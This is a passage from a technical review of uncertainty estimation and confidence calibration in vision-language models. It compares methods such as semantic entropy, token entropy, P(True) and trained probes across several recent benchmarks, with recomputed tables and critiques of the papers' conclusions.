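Huy and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on the adversarial part of VILP, a dataset of misleading or ambiguous pictures. They kept only the questions that the model answered incorrectly and divided them into a group with low visual entropy and a group with high visual entropy. A good uncertainty score should be high in both groups, since every answer is wrong, but semantic entropy was high only in the group with high visual entropy. Small changes to the image raised semantic entropy in the group with low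 visual entropy, and the researchers built their own method on this result.

This is good evidence that semantic entropy can miss a class of visual errors, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence that confident visual tokens cause the problem, because the researchers sorted existing examples and did not change the visual entropy itself. Something else about the examples could explain why both entropies were low. One candidate is a strong language prior, which would also make every sample the same. The VILP paper describes a related concern, that models rely too heavily on language.

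Visual entropy cannot depend on the question in a model that reads the image first, because each visual token's activation is calculated only from the input up to that point. A street scene with a clear bus and a blurred number plate therefore has the same visual entropy whether the question is about the colour of the bus or the number on the plate. Averaging over all the visual tokens can also hide uncertainty in the one patch that matters to the question.

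The problem seems to vary between models. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) sampled ten answers per question from three vision-language models at the same temperature. When wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to repeat its answer, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL2 gave more varied answers. Adding slight noise to the image or rewording the question helped the agreement score on Qwen2.5-VL but did little for the other two. Huy and colleagues' main demonstration used a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so their result may be close to a worst case for semantic entropy.

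Switching to token entropy wouldn't solve this problem. If the samples agree because the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, the entropy of the tokens in that answer will be low too.

### Answers that need the image to make sense

Khanmohammadi and colleagues had to adapt SAPLMA because an answer such as "red" is neither true nor false by itself. Their version uses the final-layer activation at the last token of the response, with the system prompt, image and question placed before the response. They describe this as their only departure from the original convention. They kept the original classifier design, a small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. P(IK) needed no such change because it scores only the prompt.

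The original SAPLMA uses the representation of a claim, while the adapted version uses a representation of the claim together with everything that led to it, including the type of image and the difficulty of the question. Its score could therefore predict correctness from the difficulty of the question, without measuring whether "red" matches the picture. A good result for the adapted probe would show that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the probe had found the same signal as on text.

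Semantic entropy has a related but less obvious problem. The model that compares the sampled answers is normally given only the question and the answers, not the image. Suppose the question is "Who is holding the umbrella?" and the samples are "the woman on the left" and "the woman in the red coat". If the image shows that these are the same woman, a comparison model without it will probably still count two meanings, which overstates the uncertainty. Such cases are rare in most visual question answering datasets, which expect a word or a letter, but they could be common in longer descriptions.

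### The same question with and without an image

None of these mechanisms shows how much a model's confidence changes overall when a question comes with an image. Measuring that requires matched questions and related models. Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both compared LLaVA with Vicuna, with conflicting results, but they used only text, so their comparisons cover only the effect of training on images.

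Ding and colleagues tested the effect of adding an image using Dyn-VQA, a set of knowledge questions that come in two equivalent forms. The text form might be "How many humans have landed on Mars?", while the visual form pairs a picture of Mars with the question "How many humans have landed on this planet?" They sampled 550 questions, gave the visual form to three vision-language models, and gave the text form to the language models those were based on. Each model had to answer and state whether it was certain or uncertain.

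The study's main measure, alignment, is the share of answers that the model either marked as certain and got right or marked as uncertain and got wrong. All three vision-language models had lower accuracy and higher alignment than their language-model counterparts. Ding and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are less overconfident and that their stated certainty better reflects the limits of their knowledge.

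The alignment figures don't support the second part of that conclusion. When most answers are wrong, a model can achieve high alignment just by saying "uncertain" every time. The published figures are detailed enough to calculate what that strategy would score, and also to calculate an AUROC. For a score with only two values, the AUROC formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{certain} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{certain} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr]$$

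The table also includes an experiment in which Ding and colleagues gave two of the vision-language models the text form of the questions and a version with the question printed at the bottom of the image. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Model and input | Accuracy | Share called certain | Alignment | Alignment if always uncertain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, text | 0.285 | 0.212 | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.63 |
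| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 0.252 | 0.234 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image and text | 0.185 | 0.218 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, question printed on image | 0.223 | 0.539 | 0.578 | 0.777 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, text | 0.225 | 0.839 | 0.338 | 0.775 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, text | 0.256 | 0.455 | 0.559 | 0.744 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, image and text | 0.146 | 0.212 | 0.653 | 0.854 | 0.40 |
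| DeepSeek-VL2, question printed on image | 0.208 | 0.773 | 0.435 | 0.792 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna-1.5, text | 0.141 | 0.989 | 0.152 | 0.859 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5, image and text | 0.088 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.912 | 0.63 |

Every vision-language result has lower alignment than the model would have achieved by always saying "uncertain". AUROC was higher for the vision-language model on images than for the language model on text in the LLaVA pair, about the same in the Qwen pair and lower in the DeepSeek pair. DeepSeek-VL2 was certain about roughly 3 of its 80 correct answers and 114 of its 470 wrong ones, so it was certain more often when it was wrong. These AUROC values are imprecise because there were so few correct answers, but they don't suggest a general improvement in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Two of the three models became less confident, which reduced their overconfidence but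 doesn't show that they could tell which answers to doubt.

The rows for text questions also help separate the effect of training from the effect of the image. On the same text questions, DeepSeek-MoE was certain about 84% of its answers and DeepSeek-VL2 was certain about 46%. When the questions included images, DeepSeek-VL2's figure fell to 21%. About three-fifths of the total fall in confidence appeared before the model received any image, and the rest came when the form of the question changed. For the Qwen pair, confidence changed little at either step, although accuracy fell at both.

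Ding and colleagues attribute the extra doubt on questions with images to the models' awareness that they are poor at combining two kinds of input. One result is consistent with this explanation. Both models said "certain" far more often, sometimes more than twice as often, when the question was printed in the image and everything arrived as a single kind of input. But accuracy changed only modestly, and such a large change in stated certainty could equally reflect how the models respond to an unfamiliar prompt format.

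The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL were certain about equally often. When the prompt asked for an explanation first, the language model was certain of 46% of its answers and the vision-language model of 17%. When the prompt warned that the model would be punished for being certain and wrong, the figures were 4% and 29%. The warning reduced the language model's overconfidence but increased that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It worked as intended on the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Ding and colleagues suggest that learning to process images leaves small models with less capacity for following instructions. A prompt that improves a language model's stated confidence may worsen that of a vision-language model built from it.

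The image version of a Dyn-VQA question also requires an extra step. To answer the question about "this planet", the model has to identify Mars and then recall a fact about it, whereas the text version names the planet. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe this as a two-hop problem and note that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. This could explain much of the fall in accuracy. An uncertain model might have failed to recognise the planet, or recognised it and failed to recall the fact. Ding and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states, so their results cannot distinguish these two sources of uncertainty.

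## How well do the text methods rank a vision-language model's answers?

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks published in 2026, which test largely different methods. One compares methods that need no training, another mainly compares trained probes with prompts, and the third covers multiple-choice questions about medical images. Most of the text methods do better than chance on images. The best method is harder to identify because it changes with the length of the answers, the generation settings and how the researchers averaged their results.

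### Methods that need no training

Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, covering two generations of each family and three sizes of each generation. The models ranged from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from five benchmarks. ScienceQA (2,017 science questions) and MMMU (825 college-level questions) are multiple-choice. MM-Vet has 218 open questions with short answers, and the researchers counted a version with detailed answers as a sixth set. FSVQA200 has 200 questions that call for a full sentence, and LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended instructions. GPT-4o graded every answer against a reference.

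The models gave their actual answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output nearly deterministic. Some estimators used extra runs at a temperature of 1. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the twelve models.

| Method | Model runs per question | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
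| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy ranked short and long answers best, and P(True) ranked sentence-length answers best. Token entropy at a temperature of 1 nearly matched kernel language entropy on short answers with less than a fifth of the compute, but it was only slightly better than guessing on long ones. A long answer makes many claims, and the entropy of its least certain token is a poor measure of whether most of them are correct. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) did well on sentences because each question in FSVQA200 turns on a single fact, which one true-or-false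 judgment can check.

The result for sentences is the least certain because it comes from 200 questions in one dataset. For a single model with this accuracy, an AUROC of 0.72 on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. Averaging over twelve models reduces the error, but perhaps only slightly, because the models probably get many of the same questions wrong. P(True) scored higher than kernel language entropy, 0.72 against 0.68, but that might not hold on other questions. The drop in token entropy's performance on long answers is much larger, and it also appeared on MM-Vet when the researchers changed only the requested length.

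They also checked whether the multiple-choice format could explain the results for short answers. They removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU and asked for the answer itself. Token entropy at a temperature of 1, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy were the three best methods in both formats. The format therefore seems to matter less than the length of the answer.

### Semantic entropy on multiple-choice questions

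On ScienceQA, ten samples contained an average of only 1.4 distinct answers, so semantic entropy was zero for many questions. Seifi and colleagues therefore call the measure uninformative on short answers.

Their AUROC figures are better. On ScienceQA, semantic entropy scored 0.79, the same as token entropy at a temperature of 1. When the samples nearly always agree, the few questions on which they disagree are likely to be the doubtful ones, and this is enough for a good AUROC on an easy dataset. On the harder MMMU, semantic entropy scored 0.68 and token entropy 0.72. Semantic entropy can separate doubtful answers from the rest, but it cannot rank the answers on which all ten samples agree, and it needs eleven model runs to do about as well as token entropy does with two.

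On MM-Vet's short open questions, the problem was the opposite. Ten samples had an average of 5.6 distinct meanings, so semantic entropy was often high whether or not the answer was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, while kernel language entropy scored 0.81 on the same samples. Kernel language entropy gives partial credit for related answers, so it still separates the questions when the samples fall into many groups.

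### Why temperature matters for token entropy

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 improved the AUROC of token entropy on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. On ScienceQA alone it rose from 0.59 to 0.79. If p(w) is the model's original probability for token w, the probability at temperature T is

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same and the entropy is 0.61. At a temperature of 0.1, A's probability rises to 0.9998 and the entropy falls to about 0.002.

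Seifi and colleagues attribute the poor result at low temperature to this sharpening. But sharpening alone can't change the ranking of one-token answers with two options, because the less certain answer still has the higher entropy. A second setting probably caused much of the poor result. The researchers calculated entropy after the generation software had discarded all but the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. At a temperature of 0.1, this removes option B from the example and leaves an entropy of exactly zero. An answer with original probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 also gets zero, so the score no longer separates a fairly doubtful answer from a nearly certain one.

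The coverage results fit this explanation. On MMMU, token entropy at a temperature of 0.1 had an average coverage of 0.00 at 20% risk. That is the expected result if many answers tied for the lowest entropy and more than a fifth of them were wrong, because a threshold must accept all the tied answers or none.

Seifi and colleagues generated a second answer at the higher temperature because, in a longer answer, a different token at one step changes the probabilities at every later step. A one-token answer doesn't need a second run, because the original probabilities are the same in both. A developer who stored those probabilities before any sharpening or discarding could calculate the entropy at a temperature of 1 without running the model again.

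Someone who benchmarks token entropy at the usual low temperature could therefore conclude that the method fails on images, when the poor result comes largely from the generation settings.

### P(True) and model size

Of the three leading methods, only P(True) clearly improved with model size. Averaged over the two families, its AUROC was 0.66 at 2 billion parameters, 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion. Token entropy stayed between 0.67 and 0.68, and kernel language entropy between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) scored 0.76 with two model runs, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy with eleven.

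Kadavath and colleagues reported the same trend for P(True) on text, so it seems to carry over to images. Size isn't the only influence, though. InternVL2 improved from 0.61 at its smallest size to 0.74 at its largest, while the newer InternVL3.5 scored 0.71 with 2 billion parameters and 0.74 with 38 billion.

### Choosing a method by answer length

Since no method was best at every answer length, Seifi and colleagues built a router that selects an estimator based on the number of words in the model's answer. It uses token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to 5 words and P(True) for longer ones. The two scores have different scales, so the researchers converted each to an estimated error probability, with separate conversions for answers of up to 5 words, 6 to 60 words and more than 60 words.

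The router matched kernel language entropy's AUROC of 0.74 with two model runs instead of eleven. In an optional third run, the system tells the model to answer "unknown" if it isn't confident. If the model answers "unknown", the system gives the original answer the highest possible uncertainty, whatever its score. This raised the overall AUROC to 0.79, with the largest gains on short answers (0.76 to 0.81) and sentences (0.72 to 0.79). With a fixed threshold, the full procedure correctly sorted 74.6% of answers into trustworthy and doubtful, compared with 70.2% for kernel language entropy.

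The third run did not increase coverage, which averaged 0.48 with or without it. Moving a wrong answer to the bottom of the ranking increases coverage only if the system would otherwise have accepted that answer, and most of the errors caught this way probably already ranked too low to be accepted. The third run would therefore help someone find errors for review, but it would do little for a system that needs to answer more questions at the same risk.

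These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the method for each answer length after seeing the results on the same benchmarks. They also fitted the thresholds and score conversions on up to 60 questions from each benchmark and left those questions in the test. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so all of them were used for both fitting and testing. The fitted parts are simple, which limits the likely bias, and replacing P(True) with semantic entropy on long answers changed the overall AUROC by at most 0.01.

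### How many questions could a system answer?

Coverage at 20% risk measures how much these rankings would help a system that declines to answer doubtful questions. On short answers, where average accuracy was 62%, the highest possible coverage is accuracy/(1 − risk), or 0.78. The best single method, kernel language entropy, reached 0.51, about two-thirds of that maximum. P(True) was best on sentences, at 0.65 out of a possible 0.86, and on long answers, at 0.36 out of a possible 0.70.

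The figure for short answers averages three very different datasets. Coverage on ScienceQA is high with almost any estimator, so the other two datasets are a better test:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Ceiling at 20% risk | Kernel language entropy | Token entropy, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45.8% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| MM-Vet | 55.4% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

No method exceeded 0.20 on MMMU. Kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 there, but a system using it would answer about one question in twelve, while a perfect ranking would let it answer more than half. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but coverage depends on having very few errors among the most confident answers.

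Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment, and they blame confident errors that none of the estimators detects. Recalibration can't solve this, because it changes the scores without ranking the wrong answers below the right ones. Larger models did better, with coverage of 0.53 to 0.65 from their best estimator, partly because they were more accurate. A hospital would presumably require an error rate much lower than 20%, which would reduce coverage further.

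### Trained probes in VLCB

Seifi and colleagues left out methods that need training. VLCB includes them but leaves out token entropy and semantic entropy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes only on GQA, so the other six test sets differ from the training data.

| Test set | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 12,568 | 41.2% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 9,000 | 29.5% |
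| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 4,549 | 14.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 1,725 | 5.7% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 1,720 | 5.6% |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 892 | 2.9% |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (open-ended requests) | 60 | 0.2% |

The five models came from different families and used several types of vision encoder. Each was told to be brief and wrote its most likely answer, up to 64 tokens long. Besides the five methods below, the benchmark includes prompt ensembles, the hidden-state perturbation method CCPS, and BICR, a new probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues designed to use the image. The table shows AUROC over all 30,514 test questions pooled, with the average ECE in the last column.

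| Method | DeepSeek-VL2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | InternVL3.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Self-Probing | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| P(IK) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| InternalInspector | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

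On average, the three trained probes did much better than the two prompts on both measures. However, the Self-Probing prompt ranked InternVL3.5's answers better than two of the probes, SAPLMA and InternalInspector. The probes had the advantage of 20,000 graded answers from the same model, while the prompts used none. Some of the difference in ECE could therefore come from calibrating the probes' scores on data and leaving the prompts' scores raw.

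P(IK) had the highest average AUROC of the five methods, even though it scores the question and image before the model has written an answer, while SAPLMA and InternalInspector can both use the answer. Tuning may partly explain this. Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for the best network size and training settings for P(IK), because it has no standard design at this scale, but kept the published designs of the other two. The result also suggests that much of what the probes detect is the difficulty of the question, as did Kadavath and colleagues' results on text.

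Pooling the datasets favors this kind of signal. On DeepSeek-VL2's answers, P(IK) scored 0.78, barely above the roughly 0.75 you would get by rating each answer by its dataset's average accuracy. The probes' training data included no graded answers from six of the seven datasets, so they couldn't simply have learned these averages. But a medical scan or a page of exam notation may differ from the training images in a way that lowers the probe's confidence score. The pooled results show that the probes can separate easy material from hard, but they are much weaker evidence that a probe could pick out the wrong answers to a set of similar questions about X-rays.

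The two benchmarks also don't show whether a trained probe beats a good training-free method. P(IK), a trained probe, has an AUROC of 0.77, and kernel language entropy, which needs no training, has 0.74, but these scores come from different questions and different ways of averaging. P(True) is the only method in both benchmarks and could otherwise be used to compare them, but its results conflict.

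### Why do the results for P(True) conflict?

P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.71 in Seifi and colleagues' benchmark and 0.56 in VLCB, by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. The choice of models does not explain the gap, since both groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B and it scored 0.72 in the first benchmark and 0.55 in VLCB. InternVL3.5 shows a similar gap, with 0.71 and 0.74 for the 8- and 38-billion-parameter versions in the first benchmark and 0.59 for the 14-billion version in VLCB. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the largest model in VLCB scored only 0.57.

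The questions may explain part of the gap. GQA and POPE make up about 71% of the VLCB test, and their answers are mostly a word or a short phrase. Seifi and colleagues got their weakest result for P(True), 0.63, on MM-Vet with short answers, and they suggest that a single word gives the model little to evaluate. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored at least 0.66 on each of their six sets, including MM-Vet, so short answers alone would probably not bring its score down to 0.55 unless GQA or POPE is unusually difficult for P(True).

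The two groups also combined datasets differently. Seifi and colleagues calculated AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results with equal weight. For its main results, VLCB pools all the answers first, so it also compares correct answers in one dataset with wrong answers in another. This can change the AUROC a great deal. Suppose an easy dataset has 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, a hard one has 20 correct and 80 wrong, and an estimator has an AUROC of 0.7 within each. The pooled AUROC is 0.86 if the estimator scores every answer in the easy dataset above every answer in the hard one, and 0.26 if it does the reverse.

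Real scores overlap far more than this, but P(True) does seem to run higher on some datasets than on others for reasons other than accuracy. On ScienceQA it ranked answers well, but a threshold chosen on a mixture of datasets worked badly there. If the models in VLCB were about as confident on hard exam questions as on easy ones, pooling the datasets would have lowered the AUROC of P(True) even if P(True) ranked answers fairly well within each dataset.

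P(True) is sensitive to how researchers extract it. Seifi and colleagues used Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false prompt without worked examples. They added up the probabilities of the different ways to write each option, such as "A", "(A)" and "True", then divided the total for "true" by the combined total for both options. They also switched off the usual generation settings, which discard unlikely tokens and would have forced many probabilities to 0.5 or 1.

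The P(True) scores in VLCB were mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8. Discarding tokens could produce this pattern, but so could an overconfident model, so the pattern is only weak evidence that discarding tokens affected the scores. Self-Probing, which also asks the model to judge its own answer, provides better evidence. It had a higher AUROC than P(True) on the same pooled answers for all five models. The models could therefore judge their answers more usefully than their P(True) scores showed, although pooling may have affected the two scores differently.

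Some combination of the scoring procedure, the pooling and the many short answers most likely explains the low figure for P(True) in VLCB. That figure is weak evidence that P(True) fails on images, because the method worked on the same model under another protocol. Applying both scoring procedures to the same answers and calculating AUROC within each dataset would show how much each factor contributes.

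### Does ranking quality follow the model's accuracy?

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, argue that the quality of an uncertainty score depends mainly on the model's accuracy and less on the choice of method. If so, the scores would be least useful where the model makes the most mistakes. They tested eight methods on eleven open models and GPT-4.1-Mini, using 210 multiple-choice questions for each of eight types of imaging, such as MRI and endoscopy. All 1,680 questions came from GMAI-MMBench, the medical dataset that is also part of VLCB.

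The models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.6. Some methods used token probabilities, and others, including semantic entropy, used agreement among the samples. Two more used a separate model to turn the samples into vectors, then measured how far apart the vectors were. The study did not include P(True).

The questions were hard for the models, whose accuracies ranged from 34% to 47%. The simplest method, which uses only the probability of the token naming the chosen option (such as "C"), again did well. It had the highest average AUROC over the twelve models, 0.62, while the other seven methods averaged 0.58 or 0.59. Averaging over every token in the response did worse, perhaps because it included tokens that have no bearing on the choice.

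AUROC varied more across models than across methods. Averaged over all eight methods, it ranged from 0.52 for Molmo-7B to 0.66 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Seifi and colleagues had found the reverse, with a range of 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only 0.67 to 0.75 across models.

The correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC can be calculated from the figures in both papers. In the clinical study, it is 0.77 when AUROC is averaged over the eight methods. In the study by Seifi and colleagues, it is 0.88 for P(True) but close to zero for token entropy and kernel language entropy. These correlations are imprecise because each study tested twelve models, several of them from the same family. The results of the two studies differ on the link with accuracy for methods based on token probabilities or sampling, and only the study by Seifi and colleagues has evidence on P(True).

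Lucky guesses could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

An estimator that could tell exactly which answers were guesses would still be unable to separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Its AUROC would be

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{a}\left(k + \frac{1-k}{2m}\right)$$

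With four options, this estimator has an AUROC of 0.93 for a model that is 70% accurate but only 0.75 for one that is 40% accurate. The difference arises because a larger share of the weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which no measure of the model's knowledge can identify. The format therefore accounts for part of the link between accuracy and AUROC on hard multiple-choice questions.

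If this is right, the link should weaken when there are no options to choose from. Removing the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, as Seifi and colleagues did, reduced average accuracy from 65% to 36%, but AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for semantic entropy, from 0.73 to 0.81 for kernel language entropy, and from 0.76 to 0.79 for token entropy at a temperature of 1.

Coverage still fell on the versions without answer options, to 0.23 at best, because so few answers were correct. Fazla and colleagues are therefore right that abstaining helps least where the model is often wrong, but this can happen even when the confidence scores rank its answers well.

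The results by image type show the same pattern within a single model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its scores ranked its answers best on those questions. It answered only 34% of the endoscopy questions and 32% of the histopathology questions (microscope images of tissue) correctly, and nearly every method had an AUROC below 0.60 on both. The questions had between two and five options, so these accuracies may not be far above guessing.

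The pattern did not hold for every model. Across the eight types of imaging, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was at least 0.5 for many combinations of model and method, but it was 0.06 for semantic entropy on MedGemma-4B, a biomedical model, and −0.50 for the option-token score on Molmo-7B. With 210 questions per imaging type, a single AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so some of this variation is probably noise.

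### When the correct option is missing

Fazla and colleagues also tested whether the scores would warn a user that none of the listed answers was right. They first added the option "None of the options is correct" while keeping the right answer in the list. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and ECE changed little. They then replaced the right answer with the new option, which made it the correct choice, and accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points.

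Average uncertainty rarely rose with the second change, so the models became more overconfident. MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell by 31 points, and its ECE rose by 0.27 to 0.31, depending on the method. We would expect such a close match if the confidence scores stayed the same while the answers got worse. Images may not be the cause, since Kadavath and colleagues found that a similar option reduced both accuracy and calibration on text. Models may also tend to avoid this kind of option even when their confidence in the others is low.

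The scores were more useful as a warning before the options changed. Among the answers that Qwen2.5-VL-72B originally got right, those with higher uncertainty were more likely to become wrong. The option-token score predicted these switches with an AUROC of 0.80 when the new option was added to the list and 0.65 when it replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. A clinic could use such a score to find correct answers that depend on the exact list of options, but at an AUROC of 0.65 it would miss many of them when the right diagnosis is not on the list.

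## Can a vision-language model say how sure it is?

An early test, *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 39 hard questions about private photographs of Japan, such as how many birds were in a flock, and had them give their confidence as a percentage. Both models were right about half the time, but their average stated confidence was 63% for GPT-4V (ECE 0.11) and 88% for Gemini (ECE 0.38).

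With 39 questions, the standard error on accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so Gemini's overconfidence is clear but GPT-4V's could be chance. When asked to count the birds, GPT-4V declined and stated 0% confidence, which counts as perfect calibration, while Gemini answered "100" with 80% confidence. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) also found overconfidence in most of its experiments on corrupted images.

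Models can also be overconfident without images. In the same study by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, GPT-3.5 solved 25 of 100 text-only mathematics problems but stated an average confidence of 99.8%.

### Models that reason with images

Xuan and colleagues, who also made the IsoBench comparison of pictures with text, tested newer models on college-level questions, video, visual facts and mathematics. They sorted the models into three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, have no special training in reasoning. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, reason at length in words. Visual reasoning models, here only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also use the image in intermediate reasoning steps. Every model reasoned step by step and then stated its confidence as a percentage.

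The table gives results for two of the benchmarks. For comparison, a model whose stated confidence was always 100% would have an ECE of one minus its accuracy.

| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% | MathVision accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.263 | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.440 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.313 | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.476 |
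| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.296 | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 0.548 | 30.5% | 0.598 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.350 | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.462 | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.592 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 0.613 | 28.3% | 0.612 | 0.717 |

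GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did little better than if they had stated 100% confidence every time, especially on MathVision. Only o3 did much better than that on both benchmarks.

In the video results, o3's confidence fell when the task was harder. Its accuracy was 74.6% on questions about what a video shows and 41.7% on questions that apply the video's lesson to a new problem, and its ECE stayed below 0.1 on both. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's average was at least 67% on the easier questions and at most 51% on the harder ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 74.9% to 40.8%, but its ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.549. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence fell only from about 97% to 96%.

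Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning with images improves calibration. They may be right, but both models that reason with images come from one company, which has not published how it trained them, so another difference in training could explain the result. Reasoning in text improved calibration less. Kimi-VL-Thinking's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMMU-Pro was 0.059 lower than Kimi-VL-Instruct's, but its accuracy was 6.5 points higher, so its stated confidence may hardly have changed.

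Calibration worsened when the whole question was printed inside the image, even for o3 and o4-mini. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the instruction-tuned models stayed above 0.4.

### Asking about the picture first

Xuan and colleagues also tried a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states how confident it is in the description. It then answers the question and states a second confidence, taking the first into account. They tested this on the image version of IsoBench:

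| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracy | ECE | Qwen2.5-VL-72B accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 47.7% | 0.467 | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Several guesses, each with a confidence | 49.6% | 0.462 | 51.1% | 0.447 |
| Confidence in a second turn | 47.7% | 0.436 | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Two-stage prompt | 49.2% | 0.424 | 57.0% | 0.365 |

The two-stage prompt had the lowest ECE for both models. Its ECE was 0.012 and 0.037 lower than that of asking for confidence in a second turn, but its accuracy was also 1.5 and 4.7 points higher. For an overconfident model, the extra correct answers alone could explain the entire drop in ECE. Describing the picture first seems to help the model answer, but there is little sign that it helps the model judge its answers.

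Asking for several guesses made almost no difference here, although it had greatly reduced ECE on science questions in Tian and colleagues' text experiments. The images may not be the reason the results differ, because the models and questions were also different.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Training can do more than prompting. One method developed for text, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. With o equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

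$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

The last term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when c equals p, so the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence is not enough for images, because a wrong answer can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about a picture read correctly. They trained models to write a description of the image, then their reasoning, and to state a confidence from 0 to 10 for each. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

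$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\mathrm{vis}}\,c_{\mathrm{reas}}}{c_{\mathrm{vis}} + c_{\mathrm{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6.

The training data show whether the final answer is right but not whether the description is. Xiao and colleagues therefore needed a substitute target for the visual confidence, which they calculated in three steps:

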